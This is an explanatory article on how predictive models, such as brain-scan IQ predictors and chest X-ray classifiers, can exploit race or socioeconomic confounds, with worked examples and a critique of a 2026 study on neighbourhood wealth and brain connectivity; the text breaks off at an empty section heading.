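# Shortcut learning through demographic confounds in predictive models

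## How a model can predict a target through race or social class

A predictive model takes an input, such as a brain scan, a chest X-ray or a voice recording, and predicts a *target*, such as a test score, a diagnosis or whether a student will drop out. Researchers fit the model on people whose target they know, then score its predictions on other people. If the score is good, they often conclude that the input carries a real signal of the target, for example that intelligence is visible in the wiring of the brain.

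Race, sex, parental education and neighbourhood wealth leave traces in many kinds of input, and they also correlate with many targets. A model can therefore score well by detecting one of these attributes and guessing whatever is typical of people who have it, so a high score alone does not show that the model has detected the intended signal. An attribute of the people in the data is a *demographic confound* when it correlates with both the input and the target and can produce the association between them. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the target in the data at hand but is not the signal the model is supposed to detect, and a particular model may or may not rely on it. Some machine-learning papers use "confounder" for both ideas, which Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) advise against in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*.

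Researchers in this field usually treat social class as *socioeconomic status* (SES), a person's or family's position based on income, education and neighbourhood conditions. No instrument measures SES directly, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as a postcode or a type of health insurance. A model's inputs can contain proxies too, so a model that never receives a patient's income may still receive an image that varies with it.

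The name "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, whose *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Psychologists had long known the phenomenon from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioners' faces. One medical case in the paper is a pneumonia classifier that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. The classifier combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make fairly good predictions, but it did much worse on scans from new hospitals. A demographic shortcut works the same way, but the model uses race or social class instead of the hospital.

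### The two conditions

For a demographic shortcut to be possible, the attribute must be detectable in the input, and it must correlate with the target.

Models can identify demographic attributes much better from some medical images than from others. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to sort patients into two groups by sex, age, race or skin type, using medical images alone. They measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.64 for sex from photographs of the retina, up to 0.99 for sex from chest X-rays, and up to 0.95 for race from chest X-rays. Race and sex are hard or impossible for people to identify in many medical images, but *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) reports that both can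 serve as shortcuts when a model classifies Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI. Researchers have also recovered demographic information from imaging models that nobody had trained to predict it, in seven studies listed by *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026).

Race or social class can correlate with the target in two ways, which Steinmann and colleagues call world-induced and sampling-induced. If poorer children score lower on a test across a whole country, the correlation is world-induced, and a larger or more careful sample will reproduce it. If a research team recruits its patients at a public hospital and its healthy volunteers at a university, diagnosis will correlate with class in the dataset even if it does not in the city. Better sampling would remove this sampling-induced correlation.

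Jones and Glocker put the two conditions into one equation. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the target and *a* for the group:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

The last factor is the probability of the group given the input. When it is near 1 for one group and 0 for the others, a model can apply a separate rule to each group. If the input carries no information about the group, this factor equals the group's share of the population, and the model applies the same average of the groups' rules to everyone, weighted by those shares. The first factor, p(y | x, a), captures how the target depends on the group. If it is the same for every group, knowing the group doesn't change the prediction.

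### Two models with the same score

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 children, 500 come from advantaged families and 500 from disadvantaged ones. The target is whether a child scores high on a test. High scorers include 350 of the advantaged children (70%) and 150 of the disadvantaged children (30%).

Model A detects only the group, so it predicts "high" for every advantaged child and "low" for every disadvantaged one. Model B detects a real signal of the test score, but imperfectly. It is right for 70% of high scorers and 70% of low scorers in each group.

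Model A classifies 350 advantaged and 350 disadvantaged children correctly, an accuracy of 70%. Model B's accuracy is also 70%, by construction. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random high scorer above a random low scorer, with ties counting half. Model A ranks the pair correctly when the high scorer is advantaged and the low scorer is not, which happens in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs. In another 42% of pairs, both children come from the same group, so the model gives them the same score. Its AUC is therefore 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.70 for Model B.

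Studies with a continuous target, such as an IQ score, usually report the *out-of-sample correlation*, the correlation between predicted and observed values in people the model was not trained on. With "high" coded as 1 and "low" as 0, this correlation is 0.40 for both models.

Model A's predictions correlate 0.40 with the score because the model identifies group perfectly and group correlates 0.40 with the score. When a model responds only to group, its correlation with the target is the correlation between prediction and group multiplied by the correlation between group and target, so it is zero if either of those is zero. If a model identified group correctly 90% of the time in both groups, its predictions would correlate 0.80 with group and 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 with the score.

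The two models each make 300 errors, but on different children. Model B's errors are spread over all four combinations of group and score. Model A misclassifies all 150 disadvantaged children who score high and all 150 advantaged children who score low. Experiments with planted confounders come close to this extreme. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), image classifiers had high training and validation accuracy, but in several cases they were right less than 10% of the time on unseen data in the worst group, where the confounder could not help predict the label.

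Brain-imaging models show a milder version of this problem. Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, classified people as high or low scorers on cognitive tests from patterns of brain activity. The models repeatedly misclassified the same people, who tended to be those whose scores did not fit the social and clinical profile typical of such scorers. O'Neill, Pax and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting cognitive functioning in early psychosis*, found a similar pattern in 92 patients. Parental SES correlated 0.48 with cognition among correctly classified patients, but the correlation was not significant among those the model often misclassified. The corresponding figures would be +1 and −1 for Model A, and 0.40 in both groups for Model B. The patient results fall between these, and adjusting for SES lowered the model's correlation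 with cognition only from 0.30 to 0.26. The sample is small, but the result looks more like a real signal with some SES mixed in than like Model A.

### Why held-out data does not help

The standard safeguard in machine learning is to split the data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same correlation in both parts. In another 1,000 children from the same population, about 70% of the advantaged and 30% of the disadvantaged will again score high, so Model A will again be right about 70% of the time.

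Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy problem, training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when they broke the link between shape and position. It had used location instead of shape, which no test on pictures with the original layout could have revealed. Jones and Glocker make the same point about demographic data, arguing that even a "perfect" model, with no error on a biased dataset or on a validation set from the same source, would reproduce the bias.

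Using the shortcut can improve a model's performance on held-out data. A hypothetical Model C has Model B's signal and also detects the group. Its best prediction for each child is the probability of scoring high, calculated from the counts. Among advantaged children whose signal points to "high", 245 of 290 score high, or 84%. Among disadvantaged children whose signal points to "low", 45 of 290 do, or 16%. For all other children, the signal and group point in opposite directions, and the probability is exactly 50%. Model C's AUC on held-out data is 0.78, against 0.70 for Model B. A researcher who picks the model with the best held-out AUC will pick Model C, although it detects the real signal no better than Model B does.

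If the aim is only to forecast who in this population will score high, the held-out score of 70% is still an accurate measure of how well Model A does it. In medicine, using a demographic attribute can be appropriate. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, point out that breast cancer is more common in women and that ignoring such facts may make a model worse. The score becomes misleading when someone cites it as evidence about the input, or uses the model where the correlation is different.

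### Tests that tell the models apart

All the useful tests change the comparison so that the group either cannot help or becomes visible as a rival explanation.

*Stratified analysis* measures performance separately within each level of the confound. Model A predicts "high" for all 500 advantaged children and "low" for all the disadvantaged ones, so every pair within a group is tied and the AUC is 0.50 in both groups. Model B has an AUC of 0.70 in both. Model A's *accuracy* within each group is still 70%, because "high" is correct for most advantaged children and "low" for most disadvantaged ones. Someone who checked only accuracy within each group would therefore miss that Model A cannot distinguish between children in the same group.

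*Matched evaluation* tests the model on a sample chosen so that the confound has the same distribution among people with and without the target condition. The smallest combinations of group and score have 150 children each, so the largest matched set takes 150 high and 150 low scorers from each group, 600 children in all. Model A gets 300 of them right (50%), and Model B gets 420 (70%). Matching excludes the other 400 children from the test.

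*Confound regression* keeps every child in the sample and changes the target. The researcher uses a regression to predict each child's score from their group, then subtracts that prediction from the score. The average score is 0.7 in the advantaged group and 0.3 in the disadvantaged group, so an advantaged high scorer now has the value +0.3, an advantaged low scorer −0.7, a disadvantaged high scorer +0.7 and a disadvantaged low scorer −0.3. Within each group these values average zero. Model A gives everyone in a group the same prediction, so its correlation with the remaining target is 0. Model B's correlation falls slightly, from 0.40 to about 0.37. The subtraction removes the group difference exactly because there are only two groups and they are recorded without error.

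*Cross-prediction* tests how well a model trained to predict the target predicts the confound. If we count "high" as a guess of "advantaged", Model A identifies the group 100% of the time, far better than it predicts the score, while Model B identifies the group 58% of the time.

That 58% is above chance even though Model B does not use the group. The advantaged children score higher, so any model that tracks the score will predict "high" more often for them. Model B does so for 290 of the advantaged children and 210 of the disadvantaged. A flawless model of the test score would identify the group 70% of the time. Finding an attribute in a model's output or internal features therefore shows that the model *encodes* it, but not that the model *uses* it, in the sense that its predictions depend on it. Brown and colleagues varied the amount of age information in a chest X-ray model during training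 and found that this amount was a poor guide to how far the model relied on age.

Another test is to use a population where the correlation is reversed, so that 30% of the advantaged and 70% of the disadvantaged score high. Model A's accuracy drops to 30%, which is worse than chance, while Model B's stays at 70%. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, ran this kind of test with real X-rays. They trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs, using images selected so that the diagnosis corresponded to the patient's sex in 95% of cases. Its AUC was 0.79 on the dataset's ordinary test images, 0.79 on a balanced set, and 0.46 on a set with the correlation reversed.

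The X-ray model had learned something about lungs, since it scored 0.79 on the balanced set, where sex could not help. Its pattern is closer to that of Model C, which mixes signal and shortcut. The table gives the results for all three models. Where Model C's probability is exactly 50%, a coin toss decides the prediction.

| Test | Model A (group only) | Model B (signal only) | Model C (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
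| Accuracy, all children | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| AUC, all children | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with target | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| AUC within each group | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy, matched set | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Correlation, group regressed out of target | 0 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Identifies the group | 100% | 58% | 79% |
| Accuracy, correlation inverted | 30% | 70% | 50% |

Model C identifies the group more often than it correctly predicts the score, and its performance falls to chance when the correlation flips. But within each group it is exactly as good as Model B. It does worse than B on the matched set because the group still affects its predictions even though it is no longer informative. The X-ray model had the same problem. When Müller and Berens retrained it with the rarer combinations of sex and diagnosis oversampled, its AUC on the balanced set rose from 0.79 to 0.88.

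Cross-prediction can show that a model relies heavily on a confound, but it cannot rule out an underlying real signal. This limit applies to the finding in *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics* (Marek, Donohue and colleagues, 2026) that models trained to predict children's IQ from brain scans predicted neighbourhood SES better than IQ. The study also included other tests, such as a *negative control*, a check with a variable that should make no difference. In the example, that variable could be birth month. If Model B's AUC fell to 0.50 among children born in March, the problem would be with the test, perhaps because too few children remained in the sample.

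### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Every one of these tests treats the group as something to hold constant or subtract. Whether that is right depends on what causes what.

In the causal sense, a confounder is a common cause of two variables. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk*, an epidemiological paper, also counts a proxy for such a cause as a confounder. Family wealth is a plausible confounder for the 1,000 children because it may affect their brains through sleep and stress, and their test scores through schooling. Holding wealth constant removes the misleading association it would create between the two.

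A *mediator* lies on the causal path between two variables. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, give the example of diet, which socioeconomic status (SES) influences and which in turn affects the heart. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of a real effect. Adjusting for SES is more likely to do this in studies of adults than of children. A child's brain does not determine what the parents earn, but a brain disease in an adult may well reduce their income, and a low income may worsen their health. Adjusting for SES would then remove part of the brain's effect on health.

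A *collider* is a variable that two others both influence. Adjusting for it, or selecting people by it, creates a false association between those two. Suppose 1,000 children were split evenly between advantaged and disadvantaged, and half of each group scored high on a test. If a college admitted everyone who was advantaged or scored high, all 250 disadvantaged students it admitted would be high scorers, but only half of the 500 advantaged students would be. A study of that college's students would find that disadvantage goes with high scores, solely because of the admission rule.

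Researchers cannot tell from the data which case applies. Schuler and colleagues stress that they have to decide a variable's role beforehand, from what they know about the subject. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* notes that when an estimate shrinks after adjustment, the variable may be a confounder, a mediator, a collider or none of these. Model A's fall to zero shows that its predictions contain nothing beyond the group, but not why the group and the score are associated.

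### Biased labels and unequal accuracy

Two other faults often turn up in the same studies, and they need different remedies.

When a label is biased, the recorded target is wrong in a way that depends on the group. Suppose that half the children in each group are able, and that the target is a teacher's rating. The teachers rate 100 able disadvantaged children as "low" and 100 less able advantaged children as "high". The records now show 350 high ratings among the advantaged and 150 among the disadvantaged, as in the example. Matching and stratifying by the recorded rating would still reveal Model A's shortcut, but they would also count a model that measured ability perfectly as wrong about 200 children. Fixing this requires a better target. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) makes the same distinction for chest X-rays. Men may have a disease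 more often than women, or the two sexes may be diagnosed under different policies, and a model trained in the usual way will rely on sex in either case.

The two faults can reinforce each other, because a model must be able to tell groups apart before it can learn a separate, wrong rule for one of them. Jones and Glocker relabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy and trained disease classifiers on the result. When the group was hard to detect from the images (an AUC below 0.9), the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant, apparently because the mislabelled group benefited from the other group's correct labels. When the group was easy to detect, accuracy fell, mostly for the mislabelled group.

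Unequal accuracy means that a model works better for one group than for another. A shortcut need not make overall accuracy unequal. Model A is 70% accurate in both groups, yet it finds all of the advantaged high scorers and none of the disadvantaged ones. Accuracy can also be unequal for reasons other than a shortcut. Brown and colleagues examined a skin-condition model that missed acne more often in older patients. An age shortcut was probably not the cause, because making the model encode more or less age did not systematically change the disparity. The model did encode age strongly, and acne patients in its training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue slides, states that neither a detectable attribute nor a performance gap between groups proves that a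 clinical model uses the attribute.

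## Brain scans, IQ and neighbourhood wealth

Models trained on brain scans can predict children's cognitive test scores moderately well, which suggests that intelligence is visible in the organisation of the brain. In June 2026, Marek and colleagues published evidence in *Science* that much of this accuracy comes from picking up on the wealth of a child's neighbourhood. Their evidence strongly supports the claim that the models rely on socioeconomic status (SES), but gives much weaker support to the suggestion in some of the publicity that the models detect nothing else.

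### How scans predict test scores

Researchers call two brain regions functionally connected if their activity rises and falls together while a person rests in an MRI scanner. The strength of a connection is the correlation between the two regions' activity over time. Each pair of regions has one connection, so a brain divided into 333 regions has 55,278 connections.

Much of the evidence comes from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which is following nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. In *Brain-wide functional connectivity patterns support general cognitive ability*, Sripada, Angstadt and colleagues (2021) used scans of 5,937 of these children to predict a general ability score derived from 11 cognitive tasks. They trained a model on children from 18 research sites, tested it on the nineteenth, and repeated this until every site had served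 as the test. Predicted and actual scores correlated 0.42 on average, and significantly at all 19 sites. The model adjusted for sex, race, age and head movement in the scanner, but not for socioeconomic status (SES). Testing at a new site can show that a model depends on one scanner or one city, but not that it depends on SES if poorer children score lower at every site.

### Earlier signs of trouble

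Ellwood-Lowe, Whitfield-Gabrieli and Bunge (2021), in *Brain network coupling associated with cognitive performance varies*, used the ABCD data to study two brain networks, one active during demanding tasks and the other during inward thought. Earlier studies, mostly of people from better-off families, had found higher test scores where the two networks were less strongly coupled. The same was true of 5,805 ABCD children above the poverty line, but among 1,034 children below it, stronger coupling went with higher scores.

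The reversal is uncertain because the association among the poorer children was not quite significant (p = 0.060). The difference between the two groups is better established (p = 0.003). *Socioeconomic Status Disparities in Children’s Cognition*, a review of such findings, counts a result only if the difference between groups is significant and could not arise from one group's scores bunching at the top or bottom of the scale. The poverty study meets the first condition. On the second, bunching can flatten an association but would not normally reverse it.

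Greene and colleagues found in three separate datasets that their models repeatedly misclassified people who did not fit the social profile of high or low scorers. People with more education tended to score higher among those the models classified correctly (a correlation of 0.48), but this link was much weaker among the misclassified. The models had no information about race, yet in two of the datasets they often classified high scorers from racialised groups as low scorers, and low-scoring white participants as high scorers.

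Greene and colleagues also reversed the rule of models trained on correctly classified people and applied them to misclassified people in another dataset. The reversed models were right 64% or 76% of the time, depending on the datasets. Some of this accuracy follows from how the researchers chose the groups, since the people a model misclassifies are those for whom the opposite of its rule holds. But that choice doesn't guarantee that misclassified people will share a social profile. The models also detected more than the profile, since in most cases the test score was still related to the brain measures after the researchers controlled for every social and clinical variable they had.

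In the same year, Li and colleagues reported a similar problem in *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*. Models that predict behaviour from connectivity can fail to generalize from one ethnic or racial group to another. By 2022, there was good evidence that these predictions partly reflected social position, but it was unclear how much of their accuracy came from it.

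### Ranking 649 variables

Marek and colleagues began by comparing IQ with everything else the ABCD Study had recorded. They correlated each of 649 variables, from family income and sleep to personality and medical history, with every brain connection and with the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Their data came in two halves, matched on site, age, parental education, family income and other characteristics. After they excluded scans with too much head movement, 2,316 children remained in the discovery half and 2,263 in the replication half.

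Of the 40 top-ranked variables for connectivity in the discovery half, 37 were socioeconomic and the other three concerned sleep and screen time. The replication half also had 37 socioeconomic variables in the top 40. For cortical thickness, the count fell from 35 in the discovery half to 22 in the replication half, so the dominance of socioeconomic status (SES) is less stable there. The top variable for connectivity was part of the Child Opportunity Index, which measures the social and economic opportunities in a child's neighbourhood. The researchers then used this variable as their main measure of SES. Its strongest correlation with a single connection was 0.24, compared with 0.16 for IQ, which ranked 59th and was measured by the total score on the NIH Toolbox, a set of cognitive tests.

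A model that combined many connections predicted the neighbourhood index with an out-of-sample correlation of 0.40, or 16% of the variance. In the university's announcement, *Socioeconomic factors linked to lasting imprint in kids’ brains*, Ballard and Schneider (2026) wrote that socioeconomic factors accounted for about 16% of the variability in children's brain function, and the *Science* paper has a similar sentence. This gets the calculation backwards. The model predicts SES from the brain, so 16% is the share of the variation in SES that the scans can predict, not the share of the variation between brains that SES explains. Even for the single connection most closely tied to SES, SES explains about 6% of the variation (the correlation of 0.24, squared).

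Unexpectedly, SES had its strongest links with brain regions that handle movement, vision and hearing, and its weakest with the frontoparietal network, which is active during complex reasoning. The IQ map closely resembled the SES map (the two correlated at 0.72) and did not match the regions people use for reasoning. Both resembled maps of sleep and of the effects of stimulant drugs. Marek and colleagues took this as a sign that the IQ associations came from SES, and that SES is linked to the brain through poor sleep and stress.

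### Subtracting SES

If the IQ predictions came entirely from SES, they should disappear once SES is controlled for. Marek and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they used regression to remove the effect of SES from the test data. Second, they left SES in place but tested the models on groups of 50 children in which SES and IQ were unrelated, a form of matched evaluation for continuous variables. They also ran both tests with SES as the target and IQ as the confound. The table gives the out-of-sample correlations.

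| Brain measure and test | Predicting IQ | Predicting SES |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, no adjustment | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Connectivity, other variable subtracted | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Connectivity, SES and IQ unrelated in test group | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Cortical thickness, no adjustment | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Cortical thickness, other variable subtracted | 0.13 | 0.34 |

Subtracting SES reduced the share of IQ variance that connectivity predicted from 13% to 5%. It also weakened 95% of the links between IQ and single connections, and about 70% of the links were no longer significant. But the models still scored 0.23 and 0.24 in the two tests, where a model that relied only on SES would have scored about zero.

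The size of the original correlation is also evidence against a pure shortcut. SES correlates 0.31 with IQ in these children. By the multiplication rule from the previous section, a model that responded only to SES, and detected it as well as the best model did, would correlate 0.40 × 0.31 = 0.12 with IQ. Even a model that detected SES perfectly would reach only 0.31, less than the IQ model's 0.36. The neighbourhood index is an incomplete measure of a child's circumstances, and a fuller one might correlate more strongly with both the brain and IQ. But both correlations would have to be around 0.6 to produce 0.36.

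Some of the remaining 0.23 may still reflect social background. Family income and parental education each correlate 0.34 with IQ, and subtracting a neighbourhood index does not fully remove either of them.

One result in the paper is hard to reconcile with the table. When the researchers trained models on only 579 children and adjusted IQ and SES for each other, the correlation was 0.01 with IQ and 0.19 with SES. A weak signal is harder to find in a smaller sample, but unadjusted models trained on equally few children still reached 0.30. How much of the IQ signal remains after adjustment seems to depend heavily on the method.

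### Changing who is in the training data

Marek and colleagues next trained three IQ models, each on 579 children. The first group of children came from the full range of neighbourhoods, the second only from well-off ones (more than 0.75 standard deviations above the mean on the index), and the third only from poor ones (more than 0.54 standard deviations below the mean). The three groups had the same distribution of IQ scores, and the researchers tested each model on children from the full range of neighbourhoods.

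The model trained on the full range had an out-of-sample correlation of 0.30, and so did the model trained on poor neighbourhoods. The model trained on well-off neighbourhoods had a correlation of 0.01.

The researchers then started with 500 children from well-off neighbourhoods and gradually included children from poorer ones. The correlation between the models' predictions and IQ rose from 0.03 to 0.23. Over the same steps, the correlation between SES and IQ within the training data rose from 0.08 to 0.31, and the models worked only when it was above 0.10. Results on 877 adults from another dataset, the Human Connectome Project, showed a similar rise, from 0.03 to about 0.20. A shortcut would produce this pattern, because a model can learn to use SES only if SES predicts IQ in its training data.

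SES models did not depend on IQ in this way. Even when the researchers trained them only on children with high IQs, among whom SES and IQ were almost unrelated, the correlation between the models' predictions and SES stayed above 0.20.

Restricting the training data in any way might damage a model, so the study included negative controls. Limiting the training data to children with few psychological problems made no difference to the predictions of IQ or SES. IQ models trained on girls also worked on boys (0.31), and models trained on boys worked on girls (0.29). These results make it unlikely that restricting the training data damages the models in general. But the checks are fairly easy to pass, because psychological problems hardly correlate with SES (−0.09). A harder control would restrict the sample by a non-social variable that correlates with IQ about as strongly as SES does.

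Restricting the sample by family income or parental education also weakened the IQ models, but less than restricting it by neighbourhood did. Marek and colleagues infer that neighbourhoods have a particularly strong effect. A model can only use a shortcut that is detectable in its input, and the neighbourhood index had the strongest link to connectivity of all 649 variables. That link is a more likely reason for the larger drop than how well neighbourhood predicts IQ, since income and education predict IQ slightly better.

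### IQ models that predict SES better than IQ

Cross-prediction gave the most direct evidence of a shortcut. Marek and colleagues trained 500 models to predict IQ, each on a random set of 500 children, and compared the predictions with the IQ and SES of the children in the replication half. The predictions correlated more strongly with SES than with IQ. Models trained to predict SES, however, always predicted SES better than IQ.

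A model that detected only IQ could not have done this. If its predictions correlated 0.36 with IQ and had no other connection to SES, they would correlate only 0.36 × 0.31 = 0.11 with SES.

Yet a model can predict SES better than IQ and still carry a good deal of information about IQ. Suppose its predictions correlate 0.36 with IQ and 0.40 with SES. Subtracting SES from IQ then leaves a correlation of

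(0.36 − 0.40 × 0.31) / √(1 − 0.31²) = 0.25

which is close to the 0.23 that the researchers found. So the two results are compatible, and the IQ models look most like Model C in the previous section, which combined a real signal with a shortcut.

### Why training on poor neighbourhoods was enough

The success of the model trained on children from poor neighbourhoods is hard to explain with a simple shortcut account. Those children also covered only part of the SES range, so if a model needs training data from both rich and poor children to learn the shortcut, this one should have failed too. Marek and colleagues suggest that the link between brain and IQ depends on SES in a nonlinear way, but that describes the result without explaining it.

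One possible explanation is that poor neighbourhoods differ more from one another than well-off ones do. The median child in the study scored 0.25 standard deviations above the mean on the index, which suggests a longer tail at the poor end. SES and IQ may therefore have correlated well above 0.10 even within the low-SES group. The step-by-step analysis does not settle this, because it started only from the well-off end. As poorer children entered the training data, the correlation between SES and IQ rose, but so did the variation in anything else that differs more among poorer children. Either change could have made the models work.

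Brain structure may also vary more among children from low-SES families. *Socioeconomic context influences the heritability of child cortical structure* reports greater variation among them in most measures of the cortex and in general cognition, but less in the surface area of the cortex. Marek and colleagues gave their groups the same distribution of IQ scores, which rules out a narrower range of IQ as the reason for the failure, but they did not equalise the range of brain differences. A model has less to learn from if the brains in its training data are more alike.

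Poor sleep and stress could explain both the low-SES result and the signal that remains after adjustment for the neighbourhood. The researchers' maps suggest that the models detect the effects of both on the brain. If so, the models would predict neighbourhood wealth, because poor sleep and stress are more common in poor neighbourhoods. Both also differ between children on the same street, and if they lower test scores there too, some correlation with IQ would remain after the adjustment. Among well-off children there might be too little of either for a model to learn the pattern. On this explanation, the models would be detecting something that affects how children perform, rather than predicting a typical score from signs of poverty, though it is hardly what most people mean by a neural basis of intelligence. The study was not designed to test this explanation.

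The low-SES result also limits how widely the reversal in the poverty study can apply. If most links between the brain and test scores ran in opposite directions for rich and poor children, a model trained only on poor neighbourhoods would have failed on the full range of neighbourhoods.

### Why the study did not adjust for race

Marek and colleagues deliberately did not adjust for race. They follow a report by the US National Academies, which holds that race has no biological basis and advises geneticists against using racial categories. They similarly conclude that brain imaging researchers should not "control for race" blindly, especially when race is closely related to the variable under study. In the United States, where race and SES overlap, adjusting for race would also remove some of the variation in SES.

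The researchers checked whether race or ancestry could explain the socioeconomic status (SES) findings. The SES brain map reappeared in 32,572 adults from the UK Biobank, a British health database whose participants are about 95% white. Restricting the training data by genetic ancestry also left the SES models unchanged.

Neither check shows whether the IQ models use race or ancestry, and the errors that Greene and colleagues found suggest that such models might. However, race is unlikely to be the main source of the predictions, because Sripada and colleagues included it as a covariate and still obtained a correlation of 0.42.

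### Confounder, mediator or inheritance

Whether adjusting for SES gives the right answer depends on how SES, the brain and IQ are causally related. Sripada and colleagues, who interpreted ABCD data quite differently from Marek and colleagues, proposed that SES influences the brain, which in turn influences ability. They estimated that connectivity statistically accounts for 15.6% of the link between SES and ability. If they are right, some of the brain differences caused by SES contribute to differences in children's scores. A model that detected those brain differences could predict SES better than IQ and lose accuracy after adjustment for SES, just as the models in the 2026 study did. Neither test can show whether the brain differences associated with SES affect test scores or merely accompany them. The 15.6% estimate doesn't resolve this either, because mediation analysis assumes the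 order of causes.

Children get both their genes and their neighbourhood from their parents. If some genes affect the parents' education and earnings as well as the children's brains and test scores, SES is partly a proxy for those genes, and subtracting it would remove part of a real link between the brain and IQ. Comparing siblings would help, because they usually share a home and a neighbourhood but inherit different combinations of their parents' genes. Researchers could do this with the ABCD Study, which includes siblings and twins.

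Marek and colleagues take up the causal question in a supplementary section called "Confounding vs. Colliding". They argue that if SES is a confounder, adjusting for it should weaken the link between the brain and IQ and shift it from motor and sensory regions towards the regions people use for reasoning. They found that the adjustment had both effects.

The weaker link after adjustment is poor evidence of confounding, because adjusting for a mediator or for a proxy for genes would also weaken it. The change in the IQ map's pattern is more informative and hard to dismiss. Before adjustment, the map correlated 0.42 with a map of a stimulant drug's effects and −0.04 with a map of brain activity during reasoning. After adjustment, the correlations were −0.08 and 0.16, so the map no longer resembled the pattern associated with arousal.

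But a correlation of 0.16 with the reasoning map is weak and only just significant (P = 0.045). The argument also depends on differences in ability *between* people showing up in the regions each person uses to reason, and those differences may be more widespread. Sripada and colleagues divided the brain's connections into 120 sets according to the networks they link, and found connections related to ability in 110 of them. Leaving out any one network made little difference to their predictions.

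### From the paper to the headlines

A heading in the university's announcement reads "Brain imaging reveals no signature of IQ scores", and Ballard and Schneider quote Marek as saying that "IQ is not rooted in neurobiology". The study's results support neither statement. After adjustment for SES, connectivity still predicted IQ with a correlation of 0.23, and cortical thickness with a correlation of 0.13. Even if sleep or stress explained both correlations, the study would only show what these scans can detect at ages nine and ten, not whether intelligence has a basis in the brain.

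The announcement also claims that IQ had no correlation with brain structure or function among children from high-SES backgrounds, but the experiment behind the 0.01 figure did not measure that. The researchers trained a model on those children and tested it on children from all backgrounds. Such a model can predict poorly even if a correlation exists, because its training sample is too small or too uniform. The paper also overstates its findings in places, for example by attributing the models' apparent success to shortcut learning of SES "instead of IQ associations".

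Nico Dosenbach, the study's senior author, was more measured in an NPR interview (Hamilton, 2026, *Socioeconomic factors are becoming 'biologically embedded' in children's brains*). He said that IQ and mental health do seem to have a small influence on brain development, but that socioeconomics was the dominant variable "by a wide margin".

Lucinda Sisk and Theodore Satterthwaite, neuroscientists at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote the Perspective that accompanied the paper in *Science*. Satterthwaite told Hamilton that some earlier studies linking cognitive performance to the brain "may require re-evaluation", because accounting for SES could weaken or negate their findings. That seems right, and it applies to any study that reported a correlation with IQ without considering SES. Sisk and Satterthwaite also argue, in a passage quoted by Scientific American, that the findings show a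 need for public policies that help families early on. This goes further than the data because it assumes that SES causes the brain differences. Marek acknowledges that the study does not prove that sleep, stress or screen time cause them.

*IQ's link to brain structure, function in children may be a mirage* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Russell Poldrack, a Stanford psychologist who was not involved in the study, asked whether the scans show lasting development or only a temporary state. He reasoned that SES correlates more strongly with connectivity, which changes over time, than with cortical thickness, which is more stable. When Poldrack scanned his own brain hundreds of times over a year, the biggest changes in connectivity were in sensory and motor regions, and they tracked whether he had had caffeine. If the SES pattern largely reflects tiredness, a child's predicted IQ should change after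 a few weeks of better sleep, even if the child stays in the same neighbourhood. Marek and colleagues call for trials that improve children's sleep and follow the same children over time. Repeated scans in such a trial would test this prediction directly.

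## Regressing a confound out, and how this can fail

Confound regression worked perfectly on the 1,000 children, but real data are rarely that simple, and the adjusted IQ results showed that the choice of method can matter a lot. Regression can remove too little or too much of a confound, and it can even add information about the confound to data that had none.

Researchers usually apply it to a model's *features*, the individual measurements in its input, such as the strength of one brain connection. For a feature *x* and a confound *c*, there are four steps:

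1. In the training data, fit the line x = a + b·c by least squares.
2. Subtract the fitted value from each person's *x*, which leaves the residual, x − (a + b·c).
3. Do the same for every other feature, and train the model on the residuals.
4. For each person in the test data, calculate residuals with the same *a* and *b*, and let the model predict from those.

Suppose the fitted line for one connection is x = 0.10 + 0.02c, where *c* is years of parental education. A child whose parents have 15 years of education has a fitted value of 0.40. If the child's scan gives 0.45, the model receives the difference, +0.05.

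In the data used for the fit, the residuals have zero correlation with the confound, but fitting a straight line removes only a linear relationship. If *x* is high at both ends of the range of *c* and low in the middle, the slope *b* may be zero, and the subtraction then leaves that relationship in place. Researchers can fit a curve instead, but Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) warn in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* that a very flexible curve also fits chance variation and may remove real signal along with the confound.

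### Features, target or predictions

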